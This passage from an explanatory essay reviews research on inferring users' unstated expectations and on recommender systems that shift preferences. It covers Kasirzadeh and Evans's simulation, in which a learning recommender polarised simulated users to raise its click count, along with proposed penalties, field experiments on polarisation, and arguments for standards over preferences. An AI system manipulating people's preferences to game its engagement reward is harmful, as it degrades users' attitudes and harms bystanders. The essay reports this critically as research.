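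| Grid | Size | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by the simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Across all grid sizes, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, far fewer than the number of squares. The simplified version violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within half an hour.

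The algorithm is guaranteed not to violate any expectations, provided that the model of the user and the user's answers are both correct. Both conditions were built into the experiment, but a real user might say that the robot needn't avoid the workshop and remember afterwards that the floor was wet.

The comparison is also a poor test of inverse reward design. It used a simplified version that took the two lists from the algorithm above, gave a high reward to every place on the first and a negative reward to every place on the second, and maximised the total. This version left out the two main parts of the original method, which are calculating probabilities for different true rewards and planning for the worst case. In effect it is Mechergui and Sreedharan's own algorithm without the questions, so the results mostly show how much the questions help. A comparison with Mindermann and colleagues'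 method, which also asks questions, would be more informative.

### When the user's beliefs are unknown

Few robots will have a complete model of what their user believes, so *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of possible models. Its example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to walk across the river and through the city centre. They may have been looking forward to both, but saw no need to say so because every route they could imagine included them.

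The method finds these unavoidable places, called bottlenecks, in each possible model of the user. If the robot can pass through all of them on its way to the goal, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it first asks about the bottlenecks it can't reach at all. If the tourist insists on one of those, no route will satisfy them, so further questions are pointless.

On 8-by-8 grids, the robot needed about 3 questions on average, compared with about 12 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In one of the four types of grid, the robot asked no fewer questions, because there were only about 3 bottlenecks. A program again supplied the answers, and each configuration had only three trials. Tulli and colleagues list user studies among their next steps.

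*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether language models could do this kind of reasoning. Each model received a planning problem, some of the user's goals, and the plan the user expected, which contained clues to the remaining goals. When simply asked for the full list of goals, none of the models asked a question first.

The researchers then had the models ask questions, and another language model that knew the goals played the user. The results were mixed. Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers rose from 13 to 42 per cent on problems about stacking blocks, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 52 to 37 per cent on problems about planetary rovers. After asking questions, both models more often added goals that the user didn't have. The simulated user was also unreliable. It sometimes listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes made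 false statements.

### Evidence from real people

People's reactions can show what they expected. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, searched 4.8 million conversations with chatbots for follow-up messages in which users corrected or clarified what they wanted. From these they built a test of 12,000 conversations with about three expectations each. They had six language models answer the original requests and scored how well each answer met the expectations the user later revealed. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 2.72 out of 5.

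The test consists of conversations in which the first answer left something out, so it is hard by design, and that score doesn't measure how satisfied users generally are. The other five models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A follow-up may express a wish that the first answer prompted, which no model could have inferred from the request. Still, the expectations came from real users, unlike those in the grid experiments.

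The closest test with real people and a real robot starts from demonstrations instead of a written reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too focused on the cup to control it. The demonstrations can't show which is true, just as Alice's reward can't show what she thinks of lava.

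Merker and colleagues infer what a person is paying attention to from how much each feature varies between demonstrations, since a feature the person is attending to tends to stay much the same. The robot compares the variation in each feature with the variation expected if the person were attending to it and if they weren't. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. If the distance still varies, the person probably doesn't care about it.

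In the user study, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing this explanation than after receiving no guidance or watching the robot's behaviour. This supports the assumption, shared by all the question-asking methods, that people can supply a missing preference once the gap is pointed out. But the robot can point out a gap only if it has a feature for it. Merker and colleagues also used a language model to predict which features were likely to matter, so that the robot wouldn't ask people irrelevant questions. If the model had predicted that the laptop didn't matter, the robot probably wouldn't have asked about it.

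## Preferences that change, and people who are not asked

When a robot asks how close it may carry coffee to a laptop, its designers assume that the question won't change the answer. This assumption is reasonable for one cup of coffee, but less so for a feed that someone watches every day for years, because what the feed shows can change what the person likes. It can also change how they treat other people, who have no say in the ranking.

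### Making users easier to please

A feed can get more clicks by finding posts that a user likes, or by shifting the user's preferences towards posts that are easier to supply. A system has an incentive to shift preferences only if it chooses the current post partly for its effect on later clicks. Many systems rank posts only by the immediate response, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement. Systems that rank for return visits also optimise over this longer period.

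*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a recommender that earns a point for each click. The recommender shows each simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. Posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

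Suppose each right-wing post multiplies this user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1. If a recommender shows only left-wing posts, the user clicks 12 times on average. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, the user clicks fewer than one of those on average, but then clicks 75 per cent of the remaining 23 posts, for a total of about 18. A recommender that optimised only for the next click would never show a right-wing post, because each one lowers the expected number of immediate clicks by 0.3.

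A standard learning algorithm learned a strategy of this kind, although it only had data on how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. With partisan users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on. It then showed mostly the other side's posts in the second quarter, and mostly posts from the user's own side in the second half. It used the same strategy on partisan users who weren't part of its training. It couldn't polarise centrists, and mostly showed them centrist posts.

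This strategy got only slightly more clicks than a simple alternative, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then kept to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm learned to polarise users every time they retrained it, even though a safer policy was almost as good. But the small difference also suggests that an operator could rule out such strategies without losing many clicks. The researchers built in the rule that opposing posts polarise people, so the simulation shows that an algorithm can find this route to more clicks when one exists, but not that one exists on a real platform.

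### Which changes count as safe

Carroll and colleagues propose that operators forecast how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current tastes, and a formula much like Bradley–Terry uses these to predict the next choice. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the operator has it offer a list, simulates the user's choice, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats.

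The operator then needs to know which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider fairly safe, without trying to define a good change. The first is the tastes the user started with, and the second is the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. Their training objective values each item by the user's current tastes and by these two sets of tastes, weighting all three equally.

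Suppose that, after a year on a feed, someone values an angry political clip at 4 and a cooking video at 2. At the start they valued the clip at 1 and the video at 3, and the forecast is that they would still do so after a year of random recommendations. Adding the three values gives the clip 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the cooking video 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so the system shows the cooking video, although the clip would be more engaging.

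Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that the feed is likely to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
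| Plans ahead | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Plans ahead, with the two safe references | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent over the short-sighted one, but what users ended up watching had no value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less, so removing long-term planning only partly solves the problem.

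The third recommender has the highest total because it was the only one of the three trained to raise that total. The method still worked, with a total of 15.5, when Carroll and colleagues trained it on a model of users learned only from recorded choices, and this result is more informative. The loss of engagement was 30 per cent, which they call slight but few operators would accept.

Both reference points are open to objection. If initial tastes are the reference, every change is suspect, including a growing love of chess. The random recommender stands in for a person who could see everything on the platform and choose freely, but its effect depends on what has been uploaded. If most uploads are celebrity gossip, a drift towards gossip counts as natural.

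In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that neither reference accounts for whether the user welcomes the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A feed that taught this author to enjoy mushrooms would be helping, yet Carroll and colleagues' objective would penalise it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders ask users before showing them something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. They acknowledge that a system could get around this by changing people's meta-preferences too.

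Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and question whether any neutral starting point exists. They cite evidence that people form preferences partly through the tools they use and even through the questions researchers ask them. Schools and public health campaigns also change preferences on purpose, often with wide approval. Kanwal and Tran would judge a change by whether the person endorses it on reflection, whether it rests on accurate beliefs and whether it leaves them more able to act. These are better criteria than distance from a random feed, but nobody can yet compute them from a record of clicks. Carroll and colleagues first present their measure as an alarm, and it is most convincing in that role. A large departure from both references is a reason for someone to investigate.

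### What live platforms show

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. A large randomised experiment has since shown part of the mechanism on a live platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary content moderation campaign that changed what people did on the platform. The recommender learned from their new behaviour, and the mix of content categories in the feed then changed. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended.

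So a brief change in behaviour can become a lasting change in the feed. The experiment doesn't show that the recommender planned this, or even that people's tastes changed. The campaign may have led them to try things they would already have liked, and a rise in engagement can't distinguish this from a change in taste. The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns deliberately to discover hidden preferences.

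Better evidence that ranking can change people comes from experiments designed to change them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Their main concern was affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other one. People whom a user comes to despise also have a stake in that user's feed, but platforms don't ask them to rate it.

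The researchers recruited American adults who used these sites on a computer and had them install a browser extension. The extension intercepted each feed, then reordered it, removed posts or added new ones. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings and the rest received one of the five alternatives.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
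| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
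| Add News | Added news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

Across all five alternative rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with an alternative ranking would be less polarised than 51 per cent of those without one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

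With ten main outcomes and an effect this small, the result could be due to chance. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and two similar experiments found reductions of 2.1 and 1.0 points. One of these, by Piccardi and colleagues, lasted ten days and moved polarising posts down the feed on X. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation when they switched X users between its algorithmic and chronological feeds. Choosing between the feeds that platforms already offer may matter less than designing a ranking to reduce affective polarisation.

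The Add News result also casts doubt on the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, since this ranking showed people news from both sides and polarisation fell. Although news reports differ from partisan posts, and warmth towards a party from a tendency to click, polarisation may be harder for a real recommender to produce than for the simulated one.

### A small cost to the user

The new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by about 12, but increased it on X by about 19. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not the best available even for keeping people on the site. The team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

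People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The rankings had no measurable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, although general trust in other people rose a little. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experiences worsened because the team hadn't tested the rankings with users first, or because more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". Some rankings also removed political posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

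Add News produced one of the largest reductions in polarisation but also worsened users' experience the most, by 0.068 SD. An operator who learned only from users' ratings of their own experience would probably have rejected it, because the data would not include the people towards whom users had become less hostile. But ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced polarisation by nearly as much, with no significant harm to users' experience.

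Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such rankings, because the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, less polarised users might share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. This is all plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of it. Writers might also learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate while still attacking the same people.

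A platform that used these rankings would be changing its users' attitudes on purpose, and Carroll and colleagues' objective could penalise it for doing so. Many people would welcome less hostility, but some might object to a feed that made them like their own party less. Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Researchers chose that aim, and users' ratings of their feeds wouldn't have produced it.

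### Letting users choose the values

Operators could let users choose the values rather than choosing for them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as achievement, caring, tradition and tolerance. GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and a post's score is the sum of weight × rating.

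Suppose a post about a promotion rates 5 for achievement and 1 for caring, and an appeal for a food bank rates 0 and 6. Someone who sets the weight on achievement to −0.5 and the weight on caring to 1 gives the promotion a score of −1.5 and the appeal a score of 6. Someone who sets achievement to 1 and leaves caring at 0 gives the promotion 5 and the appeal 0.

To check whether people could notice the effect of the weights, the researchers showed them two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one reordered by values. In the first study, the system used a value that each person had rated among their most important in a questionnaire. The 141 participants picked out the reordered feed 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a second study, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised the reordered feed 73 per cent of the time after changing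 one value, but only about 62 per cent of the time after changing several.

The two feeds put any two posts in the same order about 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting posts by length would probably also produce an order unrelated to X's, so this comparison alone can't show that. Better evidence is that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in the engagement feeds, while the weights people chose favoured caring and concern for others.

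The studies tested whether people could recognise a feed, but not whether they preferred it or would keep using it. The method also gives other people no say, since a user can set tolerance to −1. When Twitter users said which posts they wanted, they kept the attacks on their political opponents. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone's settings can depart from those of the population, or adding posts that express other values but have broad appeal. Someone other than the user would have to impose either measure.

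### The case against preferences as the target

Carroll, Ashton and Franklin, who had disagreed about safe changes, later joined Tan Zhi-Xuan in a more general criticism. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are useful evidence but the wrong thing to aim for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another. People construct such rankings from reasons and values, and a system that learns the ranking without the reasons may extend it wrongly to new choices.
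2. People can't always trade one value against another. Someone who must choose between a democracy where they would be poor and a secure life without political freedom may be unable to rank the two. A reward function gives each option a number, and so creates a ranking the person doesn't have.
3. Preferences change. If a person has merely learned more, the system can serve the better-informed preference. If their values have changed, neither version is better informed, and preferences alone can't settle which to serve.
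4. Many judgements that engineers call preferences are really about a standard. Someone who compares two chatbot answers for helpfulness isn't saying which they would enjoy more. The judgement is evidence about helpfulness, which is the actual target.
5. When a system affects many people, adding up their preferences requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Preferences don't provide the scale for this, and a majority may overlook a serious harm to a few.
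6. Systems should therefore follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated. A personal assistant should respect its user's values without harming others, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as time against comfort on a journey. Their point about standards applies to the contractors who judged Christiano and colleagues' robots from written instructions. It does not apply to the students who said which simulated car they would rather ride in, because they were reporting a preference in the ordinary sense.

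### What a defender of preferences can reply

A defender of learning from preferences can agree that a click or a quick comparison reveals too little, and aim instead for what people would want if they were well informed and had time to think. This approach accounts for reasons and values, because people use them when they reflect. Meta-preferences help when preferences change. For example, if someone wants to become interested in politics, a feed that encourages this serves them. The defender can also ask why a negotiated standard has any authority, if not because people prefer it to the alternatives.

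Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution. Informed preferences help when a person was mistaken, but not when the person would reach different answers by reflecting before a change in preferences than by reflecting after it. Meta-preferences can also differ before and after the change.

For decisions that affect many people, the defender can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone's preferences, and the system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that people share the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The system's utility *U* for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

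*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Harsanyi argued for giving everyone's preferences equal weight, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should consider each equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real people's preferences are often incomplete, so Harsanyi's axioms fail, and that equal weights mean little without a common scale for comparing different people's preferences. They also doubt that any company or government would build a system that served everyone impartially.

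In a negotiation, people with more power can get better terms, and some of the people affected may not take part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, where no agreement exists, systems could follow the agreement people would have reached under fair conditions. Working that out requires estimating what each party wants and how much it matters to them, which raises many of the same problems as adding up preferences.

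### A viewer and a cyclist

Suppose someone joins a video app to watch cooking videos, and a year later watches mostly clips that mock the other party's voters. They give the clips five stars. When they see a summary of what they watched that month, they say they are happy with it and happy to be someone who enjoys these clips. Their informed preferences and their meta-preferences both favour more of the same, although they might have been appalled by this when they joined.

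Counting the preferences of the people in the clips as well could change the verdict, but nobody can say by how much. Researchers needed thousands of participants to detect an average change of 0.027 SD in polarisation, so the harm from showing one more clip to one viewer is far too small to measure.

A standard can handle part of this case better. Under a rule that a feed may not try to change its users to keep them watching, the operator has done wrong if the feed steered the viewer towards the clips, however satisfied the viewer is now. But enforcing this rule requires showing that the feed caused the change, and the most direct way to do that is a forecast like Carroll and colleagues', which relies on a model of preferences. The mockery itself is harder to regulate, because people don't agree on whether a feed is more like an entertainment service, a newspaper or a public square, and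 the rules would be different for each.

Roads already have rules. Suppose a self-driving minibus with 15 passengers is behind a cyclist and could squeeze past now or wait 20 seconds for a wider gap. If each passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, waiting costs 1.67 dollars in total. If we value a life at 11.6 million dollars and ignore injury and fear, squeezing past is worthwhile by this calculation when it adds less than a one in seven million chance of killing the cyclist. No one can estimate the risk of a single manoeuvre that precisely. With one passenger, the threshold would be about one in a hundred million, so the cyclist would be entitled to less safety because the minibus was full.

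A fixed minimum gap avoids both problems, and the cyclist has good reason to reject anything less. The defender of preferences can answer that lawmakers choose the gap by weighing delays against deaths, and that people who might be either the passenger or the cyclist would prefer such a rule. On this account, lawmakers should do the weighing when they make the rule, rather than leaving it to the minibus. Rules can also conflict. If the minibus can leave enough room only by crossing a solid line, its designers have to decide which rule takes priority.

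Within the rules, the minibus can still pass at the first legal opportunity or wait for a longer stretch of clear road. That choice mostly affects the people on board, and comparisons like those Sadigh and colleagues collected are a sensible way to make it.
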